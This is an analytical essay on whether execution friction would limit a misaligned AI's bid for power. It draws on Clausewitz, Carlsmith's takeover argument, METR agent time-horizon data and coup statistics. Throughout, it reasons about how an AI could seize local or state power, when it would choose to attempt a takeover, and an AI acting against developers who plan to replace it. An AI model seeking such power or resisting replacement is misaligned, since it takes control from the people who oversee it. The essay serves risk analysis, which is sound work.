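# Does execution friction limit how much power a misaligned AI could seize?

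## What execution friction is and what it would mean for it to limit power

Execution friction is everything that makes carrying out a plan slower, more expensive or less likely to succeed than the plan assumes. Parts break, messages get lost, suppliers deliver late, and people leak secrets. The idea comes from military theory, and in AI safety it bears on how much power an AI would gain if it tried to seize it against human wishes.

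A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A takeover happens when such an AI, or several acting together, gains control that humans can no longer reverse. People who expect a takeover often argue that a system much cleverer than any person would find a plan that works. But the AI would still have to carry out the plan, and many clever plans have failed at that stage. If friction reliably stops or shrinks attempts to seize power, a misaligned AI could do real damage and people could still recover from it. If it only hinders them for a while, far more depends on getting the AI's goals right beforehand or catching it early.

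### Clausewitz's account of friction

"Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult," wrote the Prussian officer Clausewitz in *On War*, which was unfinished when he died in 1831. He gives the example of a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey before night, a few leagues on a good road with fresh horses. At the last station but one, the traveller finds no horses, or only bad ones. The road then becomes hilly and poor, night falls, and the traveller is glad to reach any lodging at all. No single mishap was serious, but the difficulties accumulated, and nobody could have listed them in advance.

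Friction multiplies in an army because an army consists of individuals, and even the least important man in a battalion can hold the whole battalion up. It can arise anywhere, rather than at a few known points as in a real machine, so chance events can disrupt any part of the army's work. Fog can keep a report from reaching the general, and rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. Clausewitz compared acting in war to walking in water, where the most natural movement becomes clumsy. A strong will can overcome friction, but doing so wears out the army. The only remedy Clausewitz could recommend was experience of war, which no general can give an army on demand.

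Soldiers have long argued about whether better technology could eliminate friction. In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, Watts (2004) identified eight sources of friction in Clausewitz's book: danger, physical exertion, poor information, resistance within one's own forces, chance, physical and political limits on the use of force, the unpredictability of the enemy, and a mismatch between ends and means. Watts found them throughout the 1991 Gulf War, even though the American-led coalition had some of the most advanced equipment in existence. On the second and third nights, low cloud over Baghdad spoiled more than half of the planned strikes by F-117 stealth aircraft. The coalition still won overwhelmingly, because friction hampered the Iraqis far more. Iraq lost 33 aircraft in air combat and apparently shot down one.

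Watts concluded that the difference in friction between the two sides decides a fight, and that the absolute amount matters much less. Showing that an AI would run into trouble is therefore not enough to show that friction would stop it, since the people trying to stop it would run into trouble too. But friction can also limit what the winner gets. The coalition won its war against Iraq and had set out to destroy the country's nuclear programme, but in the last days of the war its planners still had not identified even half of the sites.

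It is less clear how much of this applies to an AI. Watts thought all eight sources came down to things that stop people from thinking clearly and acting effectively. An AI does not get tired or panic, so some of the sources do not apply to it. Watts later reduced the list to three roots: human physical and mental limits, gaps in information, and the way small differences in combat grow into large ones. The last two do not seem to depend on who is acting. An AI that needs people to do things for it is also subject to the friction that affects them. Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, writes that even current advances in sensors, networks, autonomy and computing appear to reduce some kinds of friction while amplifying others and perhaps adding new ones.

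The most direct application of Clausewitz to AI takeover comes from Adam Elkus (2023), in The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid*. Elkus complains that in the usual takeover story only the humans meet friction, while the machine gets people to do its bidding without serious difficulty. The essay contrasts this with Vladimir Putin's plan for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which he made in isolation, relying on informants and officers who reported what their superiors wanted to hear. A machine might be better than Putin at noticing flattery. A closer case is the Uber and Lyft drivers who pushed up prices by banding together to game the software that managed them. Elkus grants that none of this decisively refutes the takeover stories, but someone who tells such a story should explain why human unreliability always works in the machine's favour.

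### Ability, motive and defence

A bid for power can fail for reasons other than friction, and it helps to keep them apart.

An AI's plan to seize power can fail because the AI lacks the ability, rather than because of friction. A rough test is whether the plan would work if every part of the world behaved as the plan assumes. If it would still fail, the cause is poor planning, not friction. The line blurs because allowing for trouble is itself a skill. A good planner adds spare parts and spare days and so meets fewer surprises, but has usually settled for a slower or more modest plan. Cleverness alone also doesn't amount to power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) expresses effective power as P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η), where c is cognitive capabilities, a is autonomy, r is access to resources, d is delegated authority, k is coordination, and η is the surrounding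 institutions and controls. The paper leaves F unspecified, so nobody can compute anything with the formula. It is still useful as a checklist, because a benchmark score measures only c, and much of the friction arises in getting hold of the rest and making it work together.

Another reason an AI might not seize power is that it lacks the motive. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that although money would help with many of his goals, it does not follow that he would rob a bank. Similarly, an AI might find power useful but not want it if getting it meant disempowering everybody. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) analyzes when incentives could let humans escape catastrophe even though a misaligned AI far outmatches them, for example because it has to compete with rival AIs for what humans produce. Both arguments concern whether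 an AI would try to seize power, whereas friction affects what happens once it tries.

Execution friction can still affect motive, because an agent that expects to fail has less reason to start. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider the objection that an AI might lose more than it gains by disempowering humanity. They reply that a sufficiently superior system should find the job easy and therefore lose little by doing it. This reply relies on friction being low, so it would be much weaker if the job turned out to be hard.

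Deliberate defence is the hardest to separate from friction. When a burglar breaks into a house, the lock on the door is a defence, which any competent burglar plans for, while a torch that slips and clatters on the stairs is friction. If the noise wakes a neighbour who calls the police, that response is partly both, because it is deliberate but an accident set it off. Watts counts the enemy's reactions as friction for a similar reason, which is that nobody can fully predict them. It is sensible to count a known safeguard as defence, and to count as friction the accidents that expose a plan and the reactions the planner failed to foresee. Friction and defence strengthen each other, since a mishap that might delay an unwatched attempt by an afternoon may end one under good monitoring.

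### The takeover argument and the premise under test

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is still the standard statement of the takeover argument. It has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, and Carlsmith asked whether all of them would come true by 2070. First, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, that plan, and that understand what power would do for them. Second, people have strong incentives to build them. Third, building systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some of these systems do seek power, with high impact (more than $1 trillion of damage). Fifth, some of this power-seeking scales up until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. Sixth, that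 disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The fifth premise, which Thorstad labels Disempowerment, is the one that friction puts to the test. Carlsmith did not treat it as a formality. He gave it 40%, and called the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial". His reasons include the need to stay hidden, the cost of computing power, and experiments that can go no faster than the real world returns results. That one judgement matters a good deal to his total. In 2021 he put the chance of the whole chain at about 5%, and with Disempowerment taken as certain the same numbers would have given more than 12%. (A year later he raised the overall estimate to above 10%.)

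Other writers pass over the step more quickly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say it seems plausible that a sufficiently intelligent system could dominate humanity, then assume that the system they discuss can. That is reasonable in a paper about the tradeoff between misaligned AI and misused AI, but it means the paper offers no evidence on whether execution friction limits power. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which sorts arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, attributes the most common pessimistic chain to twelve speakers. That chain runs from superior capability and misaligned goals, through subgoals such as acquiring resources, to humanity's displacement. It has no step for carrying out a plan successfully. The essay *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* complains that the wider debate also neglects execution, giving more attention to questions such as when advanced AI will arrive.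 Besides Carlsmith, one exception is *Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group long worried about superintelligence, which lists the "operational capacity to carry out plans" as a separate step.

### Power over what?

"Taking power" can mean taking local, national or global power. Local power is control of some money, some computers or one organisation. National power is control of one state, and global power is control of the world as a whole. An AI could do the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise with only local power and without ever governing anything, but the fifth premise, in which nearly everyone is disempowered, requires global power, whether one system holds it or many hold it between them.

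Friction need not limit local, state and global power equally. An AI that quietly misuses a company's computers depends on a few machines and on a few people failing to notice. Control of a state depends on thousands of officials and soldiers continuing to obey. Control of the world requires such obedience nearly everywhere, while every remaining government is on alert. Evidence that an AI can gain local power is therefore weak evidence that it can gain control of a state or the world, unless it can use that local power to gain more.

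### Ceiling, delay and discount

People who say that friction would limit an AI's power may have any of three things in mind.

Execution friction could put a ceiling on how much power a misaligned AI can ever get. Similarly, surprise parties have a maximum size, because ten friends can keep the secret but two hundred can't, however carefully the host words the invitations.

It could act as a delay. Roadworks may add two hours to a drive, but the driver still arrives.

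Execution friction could instead lower a misaligned AI's chance of seizing power without reducing how much power it would gain if it succeeded. Similarly, rain may stop a couple from holding an outdoor wedding in April, but if the weather holds, they get the wedding they planned.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing delays, ceilings and discounts. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites sceptics who note that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. The sceptics are discussing how fast AI could speed up the economy, and when applied to power, their point describes a delay. Elkus suspects that machines, like people, cannot win the fight to control other people, which is closer to a ceiling. Carlsmith's 40% is a discount. Replying to the sceptics that a superintelligence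 would get there eventually addresses only the delay, since a ceiling would still hold however long it had.

A ceiling, a delay and a discount are reassuring in different ways. A ceiling at the local level would be very good news while it lasted, but it could rise. If machines take over work that now needs two hundred people, for example, fewer people have to keep the secret. A delay helps only if humans use the time to notice and respond, in which case it becomes a discount, meaning a lower chance that the attempt succeeds. How much a discount on one attempt reduces the overall risk depends on how many attempts there will be.

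### Learning from past cases

Nobody can measure friction in an AI takeover directly, because no takeover has happened. The usual substitute is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. For example, if a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks, the customer can ask how many of the last twenty kitchens were ready on time instead of checking the schedule line by line. The answer reflects mishaps that no schedule lists, which makes base rates well suited to estimating friction.

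It is hard to choose the reference class. The customer could look at all kitchens, kitchens in old houses, or only this builder's kitchens. The choice matters far more for AI takeover. About half of recorded coup attempts succeeded, so a plotter's prospects look decent if coups are the class. If the class is bids to rule the whole world, the base rate is zero, but there have been too few serious attempts for that to prove much. Every case in either class also involved human plotters, with human allies and human limits, so a base rate is a starting point that forecasters then need to adjust for the ways an AI would differ.

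A misaligned AI trying to seize power would face four main sources of friction. A long plan has many steps, and failures compound across them. Secrets get harder to keep as more people and activity become involved. Supplies, machines and workers have to be in the right place. And the world, including the people in it, is hard to predict. Some people doubt that any of this would hold an AI back for long. They argue that it could act before anyone responded, use copies of itself where a human plotter needs recruits, and keep trying until something worked.

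## How failures add up over a long plan, and how well AI agents cope

A plan with many steps can be likely to fail even when each step is likely to work. Suppose that all n steps have to succeed. Let p₁ be the chance that step 1 succeeds, p₂ the chance that step 2 succeeds once step 1 has, and so on. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is the product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each of a plan's n steps has the same chance p of success, the product of those chances is pⁿ. A plan of 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time succeeds only 36% of the time. Raising each step to 99% lifts the plan's chance of success to 82%, and raising it to 99.9% lifts it to 98%.

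### Retries, spares and shared causes

The formula assumes that one failed step ends the plan, but some failures, such as a mistyped password, can be fixed by trying again. Suppose the planner can safely retry each 95% step once, and the second try also works 95% of the time. A step then fails only if both tries fail, which happens 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), and all 20 steps succeed about 95% of the time. To do as well without retries, the planner would have to get each step right 99.75% of the time, making a twentieth as many errors. So in a long plan, being able to notice and repair errors usually matters more than getting each step right the first time.

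A retry helps only if the planner notices the failure and can undo the damage. If half the failures go unnoticed, the plan's overall chance of success drops from 95% to 59%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run by an AI agent, an AI model that uses tools and works through a task by itself over many steps. The agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two changed anything in the outside world. It renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. It could easily have redone most of the other actions, but it could not take back the message once the recipient had read it. The dangerous steps in a plan to seize power are mostly like that message, because a mistake that alerts humans cannot be undone.

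Spare parts work in a similar way to retries. If a plan needs k working parts and the planner brings n, each of which works with probability p independently of the others, the chance of having enough is

P(at least k of n work) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i parts out of n. Take a mission that needs six helicopters, as the failed American hostage rescue in Iran did in 1980. If each helicopter is 90% reliable, a mission that brings exactly six has a 53% chance of keeping them all. Bringing eight raises the chance of having at least six to 96%.

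That result assumes that the helicopters break down independently. Failures are correlated when several parts or attempts fail together because they share a cause. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that bad fuel grounds every helicopter. Eight helicopters are then enough only 87% of the time, and even eighty would be enough at most 90% of the time. Correlated failures also make retries less useful. If half of all failures have a cause that will make the second try fail too, the 20-step plan succeeds 59% of the time, the same as if the planner had never noticed those failures.

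When an AI agent repeats a task, its failures are strongly correlated. The best evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across METR's data as a whole, an agent's repeated runs at a task all ended the same way 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent, according to figures relayed by Zhao (2026) in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. So an agent that has failed once is often facing a task it can't do, and running it again from the start helps much less than it would if the runs were independent.

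### METR's time horizons

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task an agent completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the agent itself may need only a few minutes.

The suite that METR used until 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent then attempts each task several times, and a program scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

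p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Because h and β describe the whole curve, the 80% horizon is not fully separate from the 50% horizon, as METR (2026) acknowledges in a note on the method's limitations. Getting better at very long tasks can even lower an agent's 80% horizon, because the fitted curve becomes flatter.

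GPT-4, from 2023, has a 50% horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is so wide because METR's test suite had too few hard tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that only 19 of the suite's software tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time but only four reliably. By May, METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

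Even before the suite filled up, the exact horizons were uncertain. METR has published an account of how much they depend on modelling choices. Which tasks are in the suite can shift a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about seven. Better results can even lower the horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because its few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the whole curve.

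Other critics have examined whether the time humans take is a good measure of a task's difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that METR had no valid human timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. They also found that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

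The estimated growth rate is more robust than the horizons themselves. The 50% horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and about every four months in more recent data. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. However, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that four reasonable models fit the same data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

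### Does the chance of failure stay constant?

The simplest account of why agents do worse on longer tasks comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. If it is constant, success declines like a radioactive substance:

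S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

where t is the human time for the task and T is the agent's 50% horizon. An agent with a horizon of two hours would manage an eight-hour task only 6% of the time. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of 0.32T, or about a third of T, which for this agent is 39 minutes. For 99% success, it could take on nothing longer than two minutes.

This is the chain formula with minutes in place of steps. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why horizons have grown so quickly. If each step fails with a small probability ε, the number of steps an agent can complete in a row at a fixed success rate is roughly proportional to 1/ε. An agent that fails on 5% of steps has an even chance of completing about 14 in a row, and one that fails on 1% has an even chance of completing about 69. So if the error rate falls at a steady percentage rate, the horizon grows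 exponentially.

Ord's model fitted METR's 2025 data well, but in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he now concludes that the hazard probably isn't constant and that it falls systematically as a task continues. The evidence comes from Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. A κ of 1 gives Ord's original model, and a κ below 1 gives a falling hazard. Zhao reports that Hamilton estimated κ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for humans.

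The difference is large at both ends of the curve. With κ at 0.6, the 80% horizon is only about 15% of T, so agents are much less dependable on short tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts. But an agent facing a task eight times as long as its horizon would succeed 9% of the time, instead of 0.4%. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 departs from Ord's model even further. The model would give a 12-hour agent an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, whereas METR's fit gave little more than one. (METR thinks that its method pushes this number down, and other reasonable methods as much as double it.)

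Zhao shows that the data cannot establish that agents get steadier as they work. A mixture of tasks that suit an agent and tasks that don't would make the hazard appear to fall, even if it stayed constant, or rose, within every task. The same thing happens with a box of light bulbs that contains some duds. The duds burn out in the first week, so the box's failure rate then drops, even though no bulb gets sturdier with age.

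Experiments that check agents step by step are less encouraging. In four experiments on two open reasoning models, Zhao compared two versions of a task, one with twice as many steps as the other. Each time, the models were less accurate on the shared steps in the longer version. The main reason seemed to be the longer lists of data in the prompt. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which tested agents on business-style decisions, found that the risk of failure at each step accelerated, and performance sometimes collapsed within 16 self-directed steps. In *InteractiveWorld* (2026), eight models attempted 120 tasks, and their success rate was 43 percentage points lower on the longest tasks of a given type than on the shortest, though the study doesn't prove that length was the cause. Multiplying together success rates from steps tested in isolation therefore probably overestimates a long plan's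 chance of success.

### Work without a clear right answer

In November 2026, METR replaced its nearly exhausted suite of test tasks, adding some that would take people far longer than the old ones and others that were more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured abilities that matter for AI research and found that some were still improving exponentially. The agents did worse on tasks that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

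METR's checks on individual models show the same gap. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not find the upper limit of the model's ability. Yet on an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did substantially better than another recent Claude model on tasks with checkable answers, but METR (2026) still thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

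A likely reason is how companies train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever scored well. This works best when a computer can score the attempts quickly. A computer can quickly test whether code works, but nobody can say within a minute whether a research direction or an alliance was a good choice.

Tests on real work give a mixed picture of how much this matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's agents can now carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives later figures from the company. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They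 succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

AI agents that can sometimes do days of work may still be unreliable on tasks that take minutes. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's measurements. For comparable models, the extrapolated 80% horizon (the length of task an agent completes 80% of the time) was 33 times as long as the real one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the real one at Google. The best models of September 2026 had an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's real horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

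Those numbers overstate the case somewhat. METR did not measure the long horizons in the comparison, which are extrapolated from a different index. Some of the tasks employees give an agent may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Still, if an agent finishes 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, the constant-hazard model predicts that it will finish 80% of tasks lasting around 50 minutes. If the agent really reaches 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes, it must be failing many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length.

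Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested something closer to running an organisation by giving six models real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, the research group that published the study. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two models in the title, which lead Epoch's overall index of AI capability. Vending-Bench tests a different kind of endurance by having an agent run a simulated vending-machine business. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that the decisions are simple but runs can exceed 20 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). An agent can fail by losing track of stock and orders, without ever meeting a hard problem.

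### Will better agents remove this friction?

For work that a computer can check, this source of friction looks temporary, even when the work demands very high reliability. Under the constant-hazard model, an agent that has an even chance at some task needs about six more doublings of its horizon to reach 99% on it, which would take two years if horizons keep doubling every four months. With a falling hazard and κ at 0.6, it needs about ten doublings, or a little over three years. METR has too few short tasks to measure a 99% horizon well, but expects it to follow a similar trend to horizons at lower success rates.

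The delay could be shorter if AI speeds up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this using internal company data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The speed-up may also be narrow. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in measures of programming and mathematics, and cautions that AI may not have improved as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

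An agent also doesn't need a one-year horizon to complete a one-year project. Cotra observes that most large projects are collections of smaller ones. If agents could dependably do tasks of about 80 hours, some might manage the project and assign pieces to the rest, with good enough records that no agent has to remember everything. In terms of the chain formula, each handover is a chance to catch an error before it spreads. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. But AI agents are cheap to run and can do far more planning and record-keeping than any human team would put up with.

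METR's older tasks bear little resemblance to a bid for power, and this is the weak point in the evidence. They are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program marks the result. The agent doesn't have to win anyone over, nobody is trying to stop it, and a failed run does no lasting harm because METR resets the computer. METR itself calls the tasks much "cleaner" than most paid work. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the length of task that agents can handle differs greatly between fields. A critic quoted in Transformer, an AI publication, replies that those benchmarks share many of the same flaws, including guessed task times and AI companies that tune their models for them. If so, the trends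 agree partly because the benchmarks have the same measurement errors.

A plan to take control of some computers would include many steps with quick, clear feedback, so an agent could often repair its mistakes. Progress on clean software tasks is reasonable evidence of how well it would do. The accumulation of failures therefore probably won't prevent AI from seizing local power for long. Taking over a state depends much more on steps like trusting an official who promises to help. The official may be sincere or may be about to call the police, and by the time the agent finds out, it can't try again. Even if the agent did everything else perfectly, ten such steps with a 95% chance of success each would give the plan about a 60% chance of succeeding. Better judgment would raise that figure, but agents' progress has been harder to show in judgment than in other skills.

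## What the record of coups shows

A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside a state to remove whoever is running it. At nearly every step, the plotters need officers and officials to do what they promised, or at least stay out of the way. There have been hundreds of coups, so they are the best available record of small groups trying to seize national power.

### How often coups succeed

Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* provides one standard list of coup attempts. They merged 14 earlier lists and checked the events against news reports and other historical sources. An event counts as a coup attempt if soldiers or other members of the state elite openly and illegally try to unseat the chief executive. It counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By these rules, there were 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%)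 succeeded.

Powell and Thyne's list of coups leaves out plots that never led to open action. News organisations often miss such plots, and governments sometimes invent them as an excuse for repression. Leaving them out makes the list more reliable, but it also removes every plan that failed before the plotters acted openly.

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, does include plots that the authorities thwarted. It also has a broader definition, which covers attempts to displace the leaders of any branch of government. Its latest version, 2.2.2, runs from 1945 to early 2026:

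| | Version 2.1.3 (February 2024) | Version 2.2.2 (February 2026) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realized coups | 443 | 472 | 29 |
| Failed attempts | 352 | 408 | 56 |
| Thwarted conspiracies | 205 | 281 | 76 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,161 | 161 |
| Successes as a share of attempts | 56% | 54% | |
| Successes as a share of all events | 44% | 41% | |

54% of attempts succeeded (472 of 880), but only 41% of all known plots did (472 of 1,161). Even 41% is probably too high, because it leaves out plots that were abandoned or never discovered. Nobody knows how many of those there were, but two for every conspiracy on the list would lower the success rate to 27%. Some of the 281 listed conspiracies could also be government inventions, which would make 41% too low. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2018* has separate columns for thwarted and alleged plots, but both rely on what officials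 announced.

Failures also take longer to find. According to the Cline Center's version history, 113 of the 161 events added since early 2024 came from rechecking other researchers' lists, including events that Powell and Thyne had discarded. Successes account for only 18% of the overall increase. This makes sense because people notice when a country has a new ruler, but a failed plot may leave only a few lines in an old newspaper. More searching would probably lower the success rate further.

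The measured success rate also depends on definitions. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares six datasets and reports success rates from 40% to 51%. The paper's own dataset counts a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for ten days. "About half" is a fair summary of how often open attempts succeed.

### Plotters choose their moment

Coup attempts succeed about half the time, but that rate understates how hard it is to overthrow a government, because plotters decide when to act and usually don't act at all. *Coups and Regimes* counts 491 attempts since 1950 across more than 12,000 country-years (one country-year is one country observed for one year), or about 4 per 100 country-years. It concludes that plotters are highly selective about when they start.

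This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the recorded cases are not a random sample of the possible ones. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models this effect with a core group of plotters who act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of being hanged. In this model, the success rate depends on how much risk the plotters will accept rather than on how strong the governments are.

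The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a plotter gains b if the coup succeeds and loses k if it fails, both compared with doing nothing. If p is the chance of success, acting is worthwhile when

p × b > (1 − p) × k, or equivalently p > k / (b + k)

If the gain and the loss are equally large, the plotter acts once the chance of success passes 50%. That threshold falls to 20% if the gain is four times the loss, and rises to 90% if the loss is nine times the gain.

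If plotters strike as soon as their chances are good enough, a strong government will face fewer coup attempts than a weak one, but a similar share of them will succeed. Similarly, climbers who set out only when the forecast gives them an even chance of reaching the summit will reach it about half the time, whether the mountain is easy or hard, but they will wait longer for a good enough forecast on the hard one.

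Some of the evidence fits this account. Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026), in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, note that attempts have become less frequent over the decades while the success rate has stayed fairly stable. Success rates also vary little between most regions, from 46% in the Middle East to 56% in Asia in Powell and Thyne's data. Europe's rate was 33%, but from only 12 attempts. The rate does vary over shorter periods, and 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded.

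Some plotters are also known to have backed out. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) describes the Cherry Blossom Society, a group of Japanese officers that planned to massacre the country's political leadership in the early 1930s. The group twice called off a coup when senior generals withdrew their support or looked ready to resist. Neither plan became an open attempt, so neither could lower the recorded success rate of coup attempts.

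Baker and colleagues explain the pattern differently from Capozza. They assume almost the opposite, that an attempt happens whenever a successful coup would benefit the participants, however strong the government is, and that the government's strength affects only whether the attempt works. On this view, coups became rarer largely because they became less attractive as countries grew richer and more democratic. It is hard to tell from data on attempts and outcomes which model is right, because nobody recorded what the plotters thought their chances were. Plotters probably do weigh their chances, as the Japanese officers did, but some must misjudge them badly.

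Even a partial selection effect undermines any argument that applies the 50% success rate of coups to AI. That rate comes from human plotters who wanted to rule and were afraid of execution. A misaligned AI could have quite different stakes. If it expected its developers to replace it next month, it would have little to lose and might try at a 5% chance of success. An AI that could safely wait for years might hold out for a 95% chance. Their success rates would then be very different even if both faced the same government and the same friction.

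So we can't infer from the success rate that an AI would have even odds of taking over a state, or that friction would stop half of its attempts. The rarity of coups is slightly better evidence. In about 96% of country-years, nobody within the state openly tried to overthrow the leader, although there are usually ambitious people around. The difficulty surely deterred some of them, but many had no wish to try, and we can't tell from the data how many were in each group. If friction works largely by discouraging people, it is less reassuring against a patient AI, because years without an attempt might mean that the AI could never succeed, or only that it was still waiting.

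### Coups as coordination games

Once a coup has begun, its outcome depends mostly on what the rest of the armed forces do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied this in *Seizing Power* (2014), using a database of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviews with officers on both sides of coups in Ghana.

According to Orbach's review of the book, most of the officers Singh interviewed said they chose the side they thought would win, out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers. They said their political beliefs had little to do with it, so Singh rejects the common view of a coup as an election in which officers back the side they agree with. Singh also rejects the common view of a coup as a battle won by the more skilful or better armed side. Both sides usually want to govern the country rather than wreck it, so they tend to give up when things turn against them.

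Suppose a colonel hears that tanks have surrounded the presidential palace. He may go to prison if he resists a coup that succeeds or joins one that fails. If the army splits evenly, his soldiers will have to fight their former colleagues. He may have a favourite, but he cares more about ending up on the same side as everyone else, and every other colonel is making the same calculation. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and in such a game a coup can succeed just because people expect it to.

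Baker and colleagues put a similar idea into mathematical form. In their model, a coup succeeds if A ≥ θ, where A is the share of potential participants who join and θ is the strength of the government. The government falls even if nobody joins when θ is zero or less, and it survives even if everybody joins when θ is above one. For values in between, the outcome depends on how many people join, and people want to join only if they expect the government to fall.

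That would seem to allow either outcome. But if each person has a slightly different impression of the government's strength, and those impressions are nearly accurate, the model gives a single tipping point:

θ* = b / (b + k)

Here b is what a participant gains from a successful coup, and k is what a participant loses from a failed one. If b equals k, the government falls when the plotters need no more than half of the potential participants. If b is three times k, it falls when they need no more than three quarters.

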